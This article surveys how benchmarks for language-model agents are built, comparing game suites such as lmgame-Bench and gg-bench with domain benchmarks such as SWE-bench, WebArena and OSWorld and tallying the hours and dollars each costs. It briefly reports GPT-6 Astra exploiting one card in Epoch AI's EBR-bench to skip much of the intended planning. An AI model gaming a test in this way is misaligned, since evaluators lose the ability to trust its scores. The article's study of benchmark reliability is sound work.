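# Games and engineered domain benchmarks as tests of language-model agents

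## What does it mean to test an agent in a game, a code repository, a browser or a desktop?

A language model takes in text, and often images, and writes text in reply. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop in which it observes its surroundings, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Researchers test agents by giving them tasks and measuring how far they get. A game benchmark scores an agent on how well it plays one or more games, such as Tetris or Super Mario Bros. A domain benchmark scores it on one kind of ordinary computer work, such as repairing code, using websites or operating a desktop.

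Some researchers think games are a better general test of agents than engineered domain benchmarks, because thousands of games already exist, they draw on many skills, and they have built-in scoring. Whether these researchers are right depends a good deal on practical details, such as who writes the code that checks whether an agent has succeeded. Both kinds of benchmark use the same basic machinery.

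### The parts of a test

The environment is what the agent acts on, such as a game board, a copy of a code repository, a set of websites or a virtual computer. An observation is what the agent receives from the environment at one moment, for example a screenshot or a text description. An action is one thing the agent can do in response. An episode is one run at the task, from the starting state until the task ends or the agent reaches its step limit.

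A language model only produces text, so it needs software around it, called a harness, to carry out its actions, such as turning the word "Up" into a move on a board. The harness also supplies the model with observations, prompts, memory and tools. A checker, usually a program but sometimes another language model, then determines whether, or to what extent, the agent succeeded. Evaluators report a success rate, which is the share of episodes in which the agent fully met the target, or a progress score from 0 to 1, which measures how far it got.

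Terms vary. Anthropic, for example, calls each attempt at a task a trial and the checker a grader. It recommends running several trials per task because a model's output changes from run to run.

### One step in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a cramped space. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a suite of games for testing language models, includes a simplified version used for training, with one box, a six-by-six grid and at most ten actions.

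The harness sends the model the rules, a key to the symbols and the board as six lines of characters. All but five squares are wall. The box has the target directly above it and an empty square directly below it. The player stands to the right of the box, with another empty square below. Pushing left would do nothing because a wall blocks the box, so the player has to get below the box and push it up.

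Suppose the model answers "Down". The harness passes that to the game, which moves the player one square down. The harness then sends back the new board, a reward of −0.1 and a note that nine actions remain. That completes one step, and two more, "Left" and "Up", put the box on the target. The −0.1 is a small penalty for every action. Hu, Huo and colleagues explain in the conference slides *Lmgame Bench* that progress or success also brings a positive reward.

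The model may also send up to five actions in one reply, so it could solve this puzzle without looking at the board again if it worked out in advance where each move would leave the player. The test's designers choose how often the agent gets to look, and that choice changes how hard the test is.

### One step in a spreadsheet

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks for a desktop computer running the Ubuntu operating system. In one task, the agent is given a spreadsheet with a column of names, some of which appear more than once. It must copy each name once into a second column, keeping the original order.

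Before the agent acts, the benchmark's software starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. It restores a saved starting state, copies in the spreadsheet and opens it. The agent then receives the instruction and an observation, which may be a 1920-by-1080-pixel screenshot, the accessibility tree, or both. The accessibility tree is a structured text list of buttons, cells and other screen elements that operating systems provide for assistive technology such as screen readers.

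The agent replies with a short piece of Python code that controls the mouse or keyboard. A sensible first action is to click the top empty cell of the second column. If the agent has only the screenshot, it must work out the cell's pixel coordinates from the image, and a small error will select the wrong cell. The virtual machine runs the code, the selection moves, and the agent gets a new screenshot. Its next piece of code might type one name or use a loop to type several.

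This goes on until the agent declares the task done, declares it impossible, or runs out of steps (15 in the original experiments). The checker runs only at the end, and the agent gets no reward before then. For most spreadsheet tasks, the checker retrieves the final file and either compares it with a correct copy or checks particular properties. The agent can earn full marks whether it typed the names one by one or used a menu command to filter out the duplicates.

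### The same loop in symbols

Both examples fit a standard piece of mathematics, the Markov decision process. At step *t* the environment is in some state *s*ₜ. The agent takes an action *a*ₜ, and a transition rule *T* gives the next state:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

A reward function *R* assigns a number to what happened. If the agent sees only part of the state, called an observation *o*ₜ, the process is partially observable.

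| Symbol | Meaning | One-box Sokoban | Spreadsheet task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* | possible states | every arrangement of player and box | every condition of the virtual computer, with its files, windows and settings |
| *O* | possible observations | the whole board, as text | instruction plus screenshot, accessibility tree or both |
| *A* | possible actions | Up, Down, Left, Right | mouse and keyboard actions, plus "wait", "fail" and "done" |
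| *T* | transition rule | the rules of Sokoban | the operating system and the spreadsheet program |
| *R* | reward | −0.1 per action, and a positive reward for progress or success | nothing until the end, then a mark from 0 to 1 |

*T* is slightly different in some games. In 2048, where the player slides numbered tiles together, a new tile appears in a random empty cell after every move. The transition rule therefore gives a probability for each possible next state, written *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), and two episodes with the same moves can end differently.

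Rewards differ between benchmarks, even though the notation is shared. In the Sokoban example, an episode's score is the sum of the rewards at each step, so a nine-move solution scores 0.6 less than a three-move one. OSWorld doesn't penalize extra steps, so a slow success within the step limit counts as much as a quick one. It also gives full marks for correctly declaring a task impossible, which is the right answer for 30 of its 369 tasks.

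Partial observation matters because it forces the agent to remember what it has seen. A Sokoban board shows the full state, but a spreadsheet may extend below the screen, and a screenshot may not show whether the file has been saved. *lmgame-Bench* uses one set, *S*, for both states and observations because the distinction is not its main focus. That is harmless for Sokoban but less so for Super Mario Bros. Hu and colleagues point out that the model gets a single image after each action in that game, so it cannot tell how high a character in mid-air has jumped.

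In principle the agent can use everything it has seen and done so far:

*a*ₜ = π(*i*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁)

Here *i* is the instruction and π is the policy, the agent's way of choosing actions. In practice, the harness determines how much of that history reaches the model. Xie and colleagues gave the model only the three most recent observations and actions, so an agent that had read something useful ten steps earlier would have to find it again. Both π and the agent's score therefore describe the model and its harness together.

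### Code repositories and websites

OSWorld is the example used here of a benchmark for general desktop use, and about a quarter of its tasks involve more than one application. Two other benchmarks serve as the examples for code and the web.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. The model receives a project's code with a bug report or feature request, and must edit the code to fix the bug or add the feature. The checker then runs the project's tests. At least one test that failed before the original programmer's fix must now pass, and tests of older functions must still pass.

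The same benchmark can involve different amounts of acting and observing, depending on how it is run. When SWE-bench was first run, it had hardly any loop between the two. A search program picked out files that looked relevant, the model wrote one set of edits, and the episode ended. But the task equally suits an agent that opens files, runs the code and revises its work, and *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a test of agents.

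*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests web agents on working websites that an evaluator can host privately: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a system for managing an online store. The 812 tasks include finding when a customer last bought shampoo and deleting a particular user's reviews. The agent can receive each page as a list of numbered elements, so it can press "Add to Cart" by writing "click" and the button's number instead of giving pixel coordinates. The reward function, *r*(*a*₁, …, *a*_T, *s*₁, …, *s*_T), takes the whole run as input, where *T* is now the last time step. It may compare the agent's answer with a correct one or check the site's database, for example to see whether an order exists.

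These three are not the only examples of the type. Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI simulate the customer-support desk of an online retailer. Their agents call functions, such as a customer search with fields for name and loyalty tier, instead of clicking or typing into windows. A language model grades the results against rubrics that people wrote.

### From Atari to language models

Researchers have tested AI on games such as chess and checkers since the 1950s. The early programs specialised in one game or a few, as did the strongest later systems, such as AlphaGo. Other researchers wanted programs that could play many games. The General Game Playing competition, described in 2005, called for programs that could keep the same reasoning machinery when the rules of the game changed. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) extended this aim to video games in *The Arcade Learning Environment*,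 which connected learning programs to the Atari 2600, a 1977 console with more than 500 titles. They wanted test problems that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble situations met in practice, and made by an independent party, so that experimenters could not tailor them to their own methods. They tuned their programs on five games and tested them on fifty others. In every game, the program received a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and chose one of 18 joystick actions.

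Language models changed what such a test involves. An Atari program in the 2012 experiments started each game with no information about it, practised for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more for its score. A language model has usually been trained on text about the game, gets the rules in its prompt and may play only a few episodes. The Atari programs acted 12 times per second of play. Language models are slower, so *lmgame-Bench* pauses Super Mario Bros. while the model computes its next action, an arrangement known as paused play.

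Much early work on language models in games focused on building agents, particularly for Minecraft. *GameWorld* (2026), itself a game benchmark, says that reliable evaluation later became the bottleneck. Suites of games followed, including BALROG in 2024 and FlashAdventure, which covers 34 adventure games. ARC-AGI-3 returns to unfamiliar games and gives no instructions in words, so an agent must discover the rules and the goal for itself. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that its testers have run GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on it. The same survey distinguishes playing games from building them, which is a test of software development.

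### lmgame-Bench and its claim

*lmgame-Bench* scores 13 models on six well-known games through a shared programming interface: Super Mario Bros., Tetris, Sokoban, 2048, the matching puzzle Candy Crush and the courtroom drama Ace Attorney. The paper reports that just showing a model the screen and asking for a move worked badly, because models misread images, small changes of wording shifted scores, and some games' scripts were probably in the training data. The benchmark therefore adds a harness with optional parts for perception and memory, standardises the prompts and checks for memorised material. The paper also compares game results with other benchmarks and describes training a small model on two of the games.

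In two sentences of its related-work section, *lmgame-Bench* argues that tests of code editing, web browsing, desktop control and the like often take significant engineering effort to build, which limits how far they can scale. It says games offer "a more scalable and skill-diverse environment for evaluating general agentic behavior". The passage cites SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld among the domain benchmarks but gives no figures for the effort either kind of test requires. *ScaleWoB* (2026), a project on agents that operate apps rather than play games, also describes resettable environments and reliable rewards as scarce and expensive to build for real software.

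The claim combines several points that could be true or false separately. One is that games are in good supply. Hu and colleagues say in their slides that thousands of game environments are accessible and hence easy to scale. But before a game can serve as a test, someone has to connect it to a model, decide how to present its state and set a limit on play. The fair comparison is between the work of adding another usable game and the work of adding another usable computer task.

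According to the slides, games also have well-defined states and actions, and rewards that a program can verify. Tetris counts its own points, whereas OSWorld needs a script to inspect a spreadsheet. But the evaluator still has to choose what to measure in a game, and an exact score can be a poor measure of skill. *lmgame-Bench* measures progress in Super Mario Bros. by how far the character travels to the right. In Sokoban, it does not count pushing a single box into place as meaningful progress, because the player may have to move that box again.

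The six games require different skills. Ace Attorney requires following long testimony and spotting contradictions, while Tetris requires fitting shapes together. But calling games "skill-diverse" implies a comparison with domain benchmarks, and repairing a large code base or moving data between desktop applications also draws on several abilities. To support the claim, games would have to cover abilities that domain benchmarks leave out, or cover the same ones with fewer tests, and the scores would have to reflect those abilities rather than familiarity with a famous game.

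## What does it cost to build and maintain a domain benchmark?

The claim that domain benchmarks take a great deal of engineering is hard to check, because few teams publish how long they worked. SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld describe their methods in detail, and OSWorld also reports the hours its team spent. All three teams had to find realistic tasks, build an environment that starts in the same state every time, and supply a checker for each task. They then had to test whether the checkers were correct, and for OSWorld this work was still going on more than a year after release.

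### SWE-bench: problems that programmers had already solved

Jimenez and colleagues took the tasks and tests in SWE-bench from GitHub instead of writing their own. Programmers on GitHub report problems as "issues" and propose code changes as "pull requests", which a project's maintainers may accept, or merge. A merged pull request that fixes an issue and adds tests provides nearly everything a benchmark needs: a description of the problem, a working solution and a way to check other solutions.

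The team collected 93,139 pull requests from the 12 Python projects. A program kept the 11,407 that were merged, resolved an issue they mentioned, and changed a test file. For each of these candidates, software installed the project as it stood before the fix, ran the new tests, applied the fix, and ran the tests again. It discarded candidates if the installation failed or no test went from failing to passing. It also discarded those whose tests called a function or class that the fix had introduced, because the issue rarely gives those names and a solver could not guess them. This left 2,294 candidates, about 2.5% of the pull requests. Of these, 850 came from the web framework Django and 11 from Flask, a smaller framework which had 2,434 of the collected pull requests.

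Most of that filtering is automatic. The manual work was in getting old code to run, since each version of a project needs particular versions of Python and other libraries. Jimenez and colleagues found that a separate environment for every task would install most reliably but take too much manual work, while a single environment per project was often incompatible with older versions. They settled on one environment for each release, which they built by hand after reading the source code and installation guides. They don't report how many hours this took, but they say anyone can apply the process to other Python projects with "minimal human intervention". They also gathered 19,000 more problems from 37 other projects for training, but did not require those to come with tests.

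The tests already existed, but the programmers who wrote them were not trying to grade other people's solutions. They usually knew which fix was about to go in, so a test may require details that the issue never mentions. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), a paper on training small models to fix code, lists over-specific tests, vague issue descriptions and difficult setup as the problems that led OpenAI and the SWE-bench team to produce a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified. People screened tasks for these problems, and 500 went into the new set, which OpenAI has since abandoned. Taking tests from GitHub had therefore postponed some of the work of checking them.

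### WebArena: copies of websites

For WebArena, Zhou and colleagues had to build the websites as well as the tasks. They sorted about 200 examples from their own browsing histories by type of site and picked the four most prominent types. For each type, they set up one working site with open-source software and filled it with data sampled from a real counterpart. Their code-sharing site, for instance, holds busy projects with many open issues as well as small personal ones. They also added a map, a calculator, a notepad, a copy of English Wikipedia and some user manuals. Everything comes in Docker containers, which bundle a program with whatever it needs to run, and scripts reset the sites to the same starting state.

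Using the live web would have saved much of that work. The team avoided it because real sites block automated visitors and change without warning, which makes scores from different months hard to compare.

The authors explored the sites and then wrote 241 task templates with blanks. In one template, the agent must create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, and each choice of sites gives a different task. Filling in the blanks produced the 812 tasks, or about 3.3 per template. This takes less work than writing each task separately, but tasks from the same template can differ in difficulty. For example, copying every code project that belongs to Facebook into an account takes many more steps than copying one named project.

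Writing the checks for whether an agent had succeeded took more specialised work. For questions with an answer, the authors and an outside annotator wrote reference answers. Two people annotated each question, and a third settled any disagreement. A program looks for an exact match or for required phrases. If a correct answer could take many forms, GPT-4 judges whether the agent's answer means the same as the reference. For tasks that involve reaching a page or changing something on a site, three authors who knew JavaScript wrote the checking programs. Each program finds the relevant content, for example through a database query, and tests it for expected words.

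One task in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark asks the agent to post a question about whether the user needs a car in New York. The checker finds the latest post, confirms that it is in the New York forum and looks for the words "a car in NYC". It would reject a good post that spelled out "New York City", even though the team discussed difficult tasks as a group and had annotators carry out each task in full.

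WebArena does not report the total hours spent building the benchmark. Five computer science students tried 170 of its tasks, one from each of 170 templates, and completed 78% of them.

### OSWorld: nearly five hours a task

Xie and colleagues give the fullest account of the labour. Nine computer science students, all co-authors, worked on OSWorld for more than three months and spent about 1,800 hours in total. That is nearly five hours for each of the 369 tasks, although it includes the time spent adapting 43 of them to Windows. People unfamiliar with the software take a median of about two minutes to complete a task.

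The students spent 650 hours on 268 single-application tasks, 750 hours on 101 multi-application tasks, and 400 hours on double-checking. Before double-checking, a single-application task took about 2.4 hours on average and a multi-application task about 7.4. Tutorials, forums and how-to videos offer many instructions for using one program but few for moving work between several, so the students had to combine existing examples and design new ones for the multi-application tasks. They also adapted 84 tasks from other benchmarks, which probably lowers the average time per task.

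Collecting the examples took about 400 hours in all. For each task, designing a starting state took about an hour, because many tasks begin partway through a job, and designing the checker took about two hours. At that rate, the checkers took roughly 740 of the 1,800 hours, more than any other part of the work.

OSWorld's checking scripts took a long time to write because desktop tasks leave their results in many different places. In one task, the agent must delete the cookies that Amazon has saved, so the checker reads the browser's cookie data. In another, the agent must add recipients to an email, so the checker looks for the addresses in the accessibility tree. Neither script helps much with the other task. Xie and colleagues count 134 different checking functions in OSWorld and five in WebArena.

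| | SWE-bench | WebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,294 | 812, from 241 templates | 369 |
| Where the tasks came from | GitHub issues | the authors | tutorials, forums, other benchmarks and the authors |
| Main work on the environment | making old releases run | copying four kinds of website | 302 distinct starting states |
| Checkers | the projects' own tests | reference answers and programs | 134 scripts |
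| Published hours | none | none | about 1,800 |

Before release, two other authors reviewed each OSWorld task for feasibility and ambiguity. Once the task had a checker, two authors who had not worked on it tried to complete the task and reported unclear instructions, crashes and incorrect scores. The team did four rounds of checks.

### The repair of OSWorld

Those checks took more than 400 hours but missed many faults. In the 15 months after the benchmark's release in April 2024, AI companies and other users reported about 300 of them, according to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) by XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld. About ten people spent roughly two months collecting, confirming and fixing them. If they worked full time, that is around 3,200 hours, compared with 1,800 to build the benchmark. XLANG Lab doesn't give the hours, so the true figure could be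 much lower. The group had also spent hundreds of hours on maintenance between the release and this repair. It concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

Some faults came from websites that had changed. The internet speed test at speedtest.net dropped the file export that one task depended on, and the car rental company Budget added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. Other sites blocked connections. The repair team rewrote some checkers to look at a page's address, which changes less often than its layout. They also routed some traffic through intermediary servers and moved some tasks to similar sites, such as from one ticket seller to another. Because dates pass and venues fill up, the team widened the period for booking tasks from four months to at least eight.

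Other faults came from ambiguous instructions. It was unclear which shades counted as purple in a request for a purple background, and "Fill all blank cells" could mean the whole sheet or a particular range. In the image editor GIMP, resizing an image and resizing a layer are different operations, and some tasks didn't specify which was required. One task told the agent to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth was already unavailable, so it was unclear whether the agent should report success or declare the task impossible.

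A third group of faults arose when the agent found a valid solution that the checker's author had not foreseen. One task required joining two data files but did not specify what to do with the second file's header row, so several results were correct. Another required double spacing in two paragraphs with an empty line between them, and the agent could reasonably change the spacing of that line or leave it alone. The benchmark listed customising the background of the code editor VS Code as impossible, so the checker failed agents that found an add-on to do it.

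The remaining faults concerned timing. In one task the agent had to paste a screenshot where the user's cursor was. The setup script opened a document and pressed the down key eight times to move the cursor to the ninth line. If the word processor was still loading, those key presses did nothing and the episode started with the cursor on the wrong line. After the team moved OSWorld to rented cloud machines, the office software at first took a minute to open. The team changed the setup scripts to wait for a file to open.

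WebArena's copied websites prevent most faults of the first kind, and XLANG Lab has started building simulated pages for the same reason. Copying a site doesn't prevent faults caused by vague wording or unexpected solutions, as the "car in NYC" checker shows. These faults are harder to budget for, because better agents try solutions that weaker ones never reached and so expose gaps in checkers that had seemed to work.

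Maintainers also have to get everyone to use the same version. XLANG Lab found that most people who discovered a fault had little reason to report it. They fixed their own copies, or changed tasks to get higher scores, and published results that nobody could compare. The group now offers to run other teams' agents itself. Its cloud system can run 50 environments at once, which shortens a full evaluation from more than ten hours to minutes.

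### Epoch AI's review of the repaired version

Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, reviewed OSWorld after the repair. One reviewer inspected all 361 tasks that evaluators normally use, which exclude eight that need Google Drive. This reviewer recorded whether each task contained a serious error, whether an agent could do it using only a terminal (a window for typing commands), and whether scripts could replace much of the intended clicking. A second reviewer checked a random sample, and most of the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed. The percentages are estimates, and the reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether an instruction was too ambiguous to be fair.

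About 10% of the tasks, or roughly 36, still had errors that made them invalid. In one, the checker's correct answer to a calculation was set to 24.93, but the reviewers got 25.27. Another task was to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, and its checker also required a time of noon, which the instruction never mentioned. A third was to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet, and its checker passed any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. The first two errors lower agents' scores and the third raises them, so adding ten points to a published score would not correct it.

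About 10% of tasks still rely on live data from the internet after the repair. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor, and the checker looks for page elements at exact positions in the site's code. The task will break the next time TripAdvisor rearranges that page.

About 15% of tasks need only a terminal. Some were clearly meant that way, such as a request to use the command line to force a frozen program to quit. In a further 30%, the agent can replace much of the mouse work with typed commands and short Python scripts, for example by filling a spreadsheet's blank cells with a program. Epoch AI doesn't count this as an error, since using a terminal is part of using a computer. But an agent can raise its score a good deal by getting better at writing scripts, without getting better at reading a screen or using a mouse.

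The reviewers also found that about 10% of the task instructions had changed again since July 2025. Each correction makes the test more accurate, but it can also raise scores without any agent having improved. XLANG Lab says that in the July update it mostly changed checkers and rewrote instructions only when necessary, to keep old and new scores comparable, while Epoch AI says that most instructions changed. Either way, comparing scores from before and after the update is risky.

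These problems don't make OSWorld unusually bad, since Epoch AI considers an error rate of 10% normal for AI benchmarks. Two thousand hours or more of skilled work seem to have produced a benchmark of ordinary reliability.

### What a task costs in dollars

Published prices are scarce. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), an Amazon paper on generating agent tests automatically, estimates that having experts write a task costs $500 to $1,000, including the environment, the checker and quality assurance. A set of 50 tasks would cost $25,000 to $50,000. At the same rate, OSWorld's 369 tasks would have cost about $185,000 to $370,000 before any repairs.

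The estimate calls for some caution because the authors compare their own system against it and don't say how they arrived at it. They also estimate that an expert needs only 1 to 1.5 hours per task, which would mean paying at least $330 an hour. If a task took five hours, as in OSWorld, the rate would be between $100 and $200 an hour, which is easier to believe.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, also put the cost of a full run of SWE-bench, WebArena or OSWorld at thousands of dollars per model, but they don't break that figure down. They found that none of the eight agent-benchmark papers they examined reported the cost of its own runs, though a single auditor scored the papers, sometimes from incomplete text. They suspect that the expense explains why some researchers test on part of a benchmark without saying so. It also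 makes maintenance more expensive, because after a repair someone has to rerun the older models to make their scores comparable with new ones.

### Can software build the tests instead?

All these figures are for benchmarks that people built largely by hand. Language models can now write much of the code, and two projects from 2026 use them to produce the task, the environment and the checker together.

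AutoGym works out how to solve a task before it builds the environment. A language model takes a short description of a business setting and a list of the tools the agent may use, and invents a company and an employee. It then drafts a blueprint that specifies which data the answer depends on, which steps lead to it, what the agent must report and what misleading material to plant. AutoGym builds a matching database and gets the correct answer by carrying out the blueprint's steps on the finished database, rather than using a number the model made up along the way. It builds the checker from that answer and the blueprint. If a validation step finds missing data or a second defensible answer, AutoGym repairs the faulty part.

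In the paper's main example, a purchasing manager asks whether the firm's Asia-Pacific suppliers are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". The agent has to find the 96 relevant deliveries in a log and calculate that 78 of them (81.25%) arrived on time. It then has to compare that rate with a 90% standard in a separate table of company policies. The log shows only 50 rows at a time, and the policy table also contains an 85% standard for a different measure. The checker accepts an answer if the rate is within one percentage point of 81.25% and the standard and conclusion are correct.

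Noronha and colleagues generated two batches of 350 office tasks and kept 297 and 280 of them after three rounds of repair. In the harder batch, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged below 0.30 over eight attempts on 57% of tasks before the repairs and on 39% afterwards. A good part of the apparent difficulty had come from broken tasks, and without the repairs those faults would have looked like weaknesses in the model.

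Generation costs $2 to $8 a task, which the paper describes as a hundredfold saving. The paper also claims a speedup of roughly a hundred times, but that compares 20 parallel generation jobs with experts who take two to four weeks to produce 50 tasks. For a single task, it reports 15.6 minutes for generation and 1 to 1.5 hours for an expert.

The *ScaleWoB* project makes imitations of commercial phone apps. A coding agent receives a description of an app, sometimes with screenshots, and writes a design document. It builds the app as a web page with no outside server, reviews the result, revises the design and repeats, 15 times in one example. A second stage adds invented data, tasks and checkers. Outsiders usually can't see what a commercial app has stored, but in an imitation the checker can read the data directly. For a task that asks the agent being tested to turn a video app's theme pink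 and set playback to 4K, the checker reads the two saved settings.

The *ScaleWoB* team has produced more than 100 environments and 1,000 tasks in this way. It also ran five agents on 20 similar tasks in 17 real apps, and they ranked in the same order as in the imitations. That is encouraging, but 20 tasks are few, and a matching order doesn't show that the success rates match. The team gives no cost per environment.

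Both systems also leave out some of what made the older benchmarks expensive. AutoGym's office tasks give the agent seven tools, for jobs such as reading documents and looking up contacts, but no desktop to operate. A language model that graded the set gave its lowest mark to the realism of the interface. *ScaleWoB* covers only tasks within a single app, while OSWorld also includes tasks across applications, which took three times as long to create as its single-app tasks.

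People still have to confirm that the results make sense. Human inspectors checked every office task that AutoGym kept to confirm that the agent could reach the answer with the access it had, that the misleading material left at least one way to solve the task, and that the checker matched the request. For a smaller set of 92 tasks about dates and times, the paper describes manual inspection only of the ten that were not easy for Claude Opus 4.6.

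In *ScaleWoB*, an agent tries each new task, and human experts examine the failures to decide whether the agent or the environment was at fault. The team provisionally accepts the tasks the agent passes. This procedure is good at catching checkers that are too strict, but it can miss those that are too lax, because a pass doesn't prompt a review. The team also inspects a random sample, and it verified by hand all 120 tasks in the published benchmark, about an eighth of those the system had generated.

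Neither paper says how long the human checking took, and AutoGym's $2 to $8 excludes it. OSWorld needed a little over an hour per task for double-checking alone. At $100 to $200 an hour, the same care would add about $110 to $220 to each generated task. Generating tasks would still be four or five times cheaper than having experts write them, but far from a hundred times cheaper, and most of the money would go to human checking.

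## Are games cheaper to supply in large numbers?

Online shops and catalogues list hundreds of thousands of computer games, yet lmgame-Bench contains six and FlashAdventure 34. To turn games into tests, evaluators either connect models to commercial games, describe games in a small language that one engine can run, or have a language model write new games.

Describing or generating games takes little effort. A new game can take about half an hour of human work, compared with nearly five hours for an OSWorld task. But the savings are largest for short, simple games, and they don't reduce the cost of running a model through thousands of moves.

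### Connecting a model to existing games

A finished game comes with rules, artwork, levels and usually a way to win or lose, but the evaluator has to supply everything else the test needs. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists several obstacles. Licences keep most commercial games out of public benchmarks unless the developer agrees. Games run on many engines and operating systems, so one interface won't fit them all. Companies rarely release records of how people play, which evaluators would need to compare models with humans. Many games also keep running while a slow model generates its next action, and a model may have been trained on material about a famous game.

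Researchers have made some progress on the interface. Luo and colleagues describe two agents, NitroGen and SIMA 2, that each reuse their trained weights across commercial games, including The Witcher 3 and No Man's Sky. Evaluators still have to measure how well the agent did. *GameWorld* required defining by hand which parts of each game's state the checker could read.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* is a digital version of a little-known commercial board game about exploring a wilderness. It tests whether a model improves over ten attempts. Each attempt covers the first five in-game days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25. An experienced player needs two to four hours to complete one. Epoch AI uses the game's content for research and commentary and doesn't distribute it, so other evaluators can't simply download the test.

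Like OSWorld, EBR-bench has needed repairs. An outside audit found a bug in the game engine. Then GPT-6 Astra used one card to avoid much of the planning around fatigue and travel. Epoch AI banned the card and replaced the scores of three other models with results from the new version.

A publisher can remove the licensing problem by supplying its own games. The publisher Arkadium has opened public leaderboards for three of its games (Block Champ, Daily Crossword and Gin Rummy) and says it will add more every month. It also offers to build games for particular research aims.

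### Describing games in a small language

An engine that reads game descriptions can use one interface for every game written in its language. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapts an older research framework with 118 arcade-style games. Each game has one file of rules and up to five levels, for a total of 540 levels. Software translates the rules into English, draws the current level as a grid of characters and lists the available actions. For example, it turns a line of code about a key into a sentence saying that the avatar obtains the key by touching it. The team had to write this translator only once because all the games share one format. Other programs can generate new rules and levels in the same language, which is why the paper's title includes the phrase "infinite games".

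PuzzleScript is a similar language for grid puzzles, which the game designer Stephen Lavelle published in 2013. It expresses the main rule of Sokoban in one line:

`[ > Player | Crate ] -> [ > Player | > Crate ]`

The left side of the rule describes a player moving towards a crate in the next cell. The right side makes the crate move in the same direction. Another line gives the condition for winning, such as having every crate on a target, so the game's author has already written the checker.

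Hobbyists have used PuzzleScript for years. In *PuzzleJAX*, Earle, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected more than 26,000 PuzzleScript game files that people had saved or shared. Many were versions of the same game, and keeping only the latest version of each left more than 8,000 games. The paper describes the finished benchmark as having over 2,500 distinct environments.

Earle and colleagues' main task was to rebuild the PuzzleScript engine so that it ran fast enough to train agents. Checking the games was largely automatic. A search program looked for a solution to each level in the original engine, for at most a minute or 100,000 steps. Software then replayed the solution in the new engine, or the best attempt if the search had found no solution, and compared the results. One of the two new versions matched the original in more than 99% of cases. A match therefore shows that the copy is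 faithful, but not that the level is solvable or good.

Licensing is easier here too, though not entirely settled. PuzzleScript has an open licence. Most of the games the paper features come from a public gallery that displays them with their authors' permission. Thousands of others come from files people posted online, and posting a file does not by itself license others to reuse it.

### Having a language model write the games

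In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write 1,000 two-player games, each with a rulebook, working code and a description of the possible moves. Generating them cost $1,162, and the 126 games that passed the checks form a benchmark called gg-bench.

Software did nearly all of the checking. It removed games that crashed, needed too much computation or never ended. For each remaining game, it trained a program by having it play against itself for a million steps, and saved a copy at four points. It kept the game only if one copy beat another in at least five of their six matches. The losing copy became the language model's opponent, so the opponent was known to be beatable.

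Generation therefore cost about $9 per surviving game, excluding the cost of training the opponents. Verma and colleagues played ten of the 126 games themselves and found that the code matched the rules in every one.

The filters also changed the mix of games. Number games, in which players choose or manipulate numbers, rose from 20.3% of the set to 36.7%, while combat games fell from 31.1% to 9.4%. The team suspects that number games are easier to program correctly. The results also depend on which model writes the games. When GPT-4o wrote 1,000 games, only ten passed the filters, and eight of those were near-copies of tic-tac-toe.

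That comparison suggests that generated games will get cheaper as models improve. Luo and colleagues cite an Anthropic engineer's report that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the first version of a browser shooting game from a single prompt in about eight hours, without human feedback.

### AI GameStore's case for human games

A language model can invent endless games, but success at them may be weak evidence of the abilities people use. AI GameStore therefore copies games that people designed for other people. Ying and colleagues argue that people make games as simplified versions of real activities, such as planning, managing resources, moving through a physical space or deceiving a rival. People must also be able to learn and enjoy a game, which rules out tasks that are trivial or hopelessly hard. So the full range of games that people could invent and enjoy should require most of the abilities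 they need in life.

They call this range the "Multiverse of Human Games". To test general intelligence, they propose drawing a representative sample of these games and comparing how well machines and typical people learn to play them in the same amount of time. This is more specific than the older idea of testing a machine in every environment that a computer could run, most of which would be meaningless to a person.

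The argument is a good reason to look for tests among popular games, but it is less convincing as a claim about coverage. People choose games for fun, so dull but important work such as checking invoices may get too little weight. The argument also depends on the sample of games being representative, which is hard to achieve while keeping the games cheap to supply.

### From 7,500 store listings to 100 games

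The team began with 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and Steam, a large shop for computer games. It kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored each remaining game from 0 to 100 for suitability. A suitable game was playable within a few minutes, could run in a web browser, gave a numerical score and, unlike poker, didn't require much specialised knowledge. This left 100 games.

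These criteria make the games easier to copy and score, but they also exclude much of what people play. A long role-playing game or strategy campaign is unlikely to meet the criteria. The first set therefore consists mostly of short casual games, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it is a small sample of some of the simplest games.

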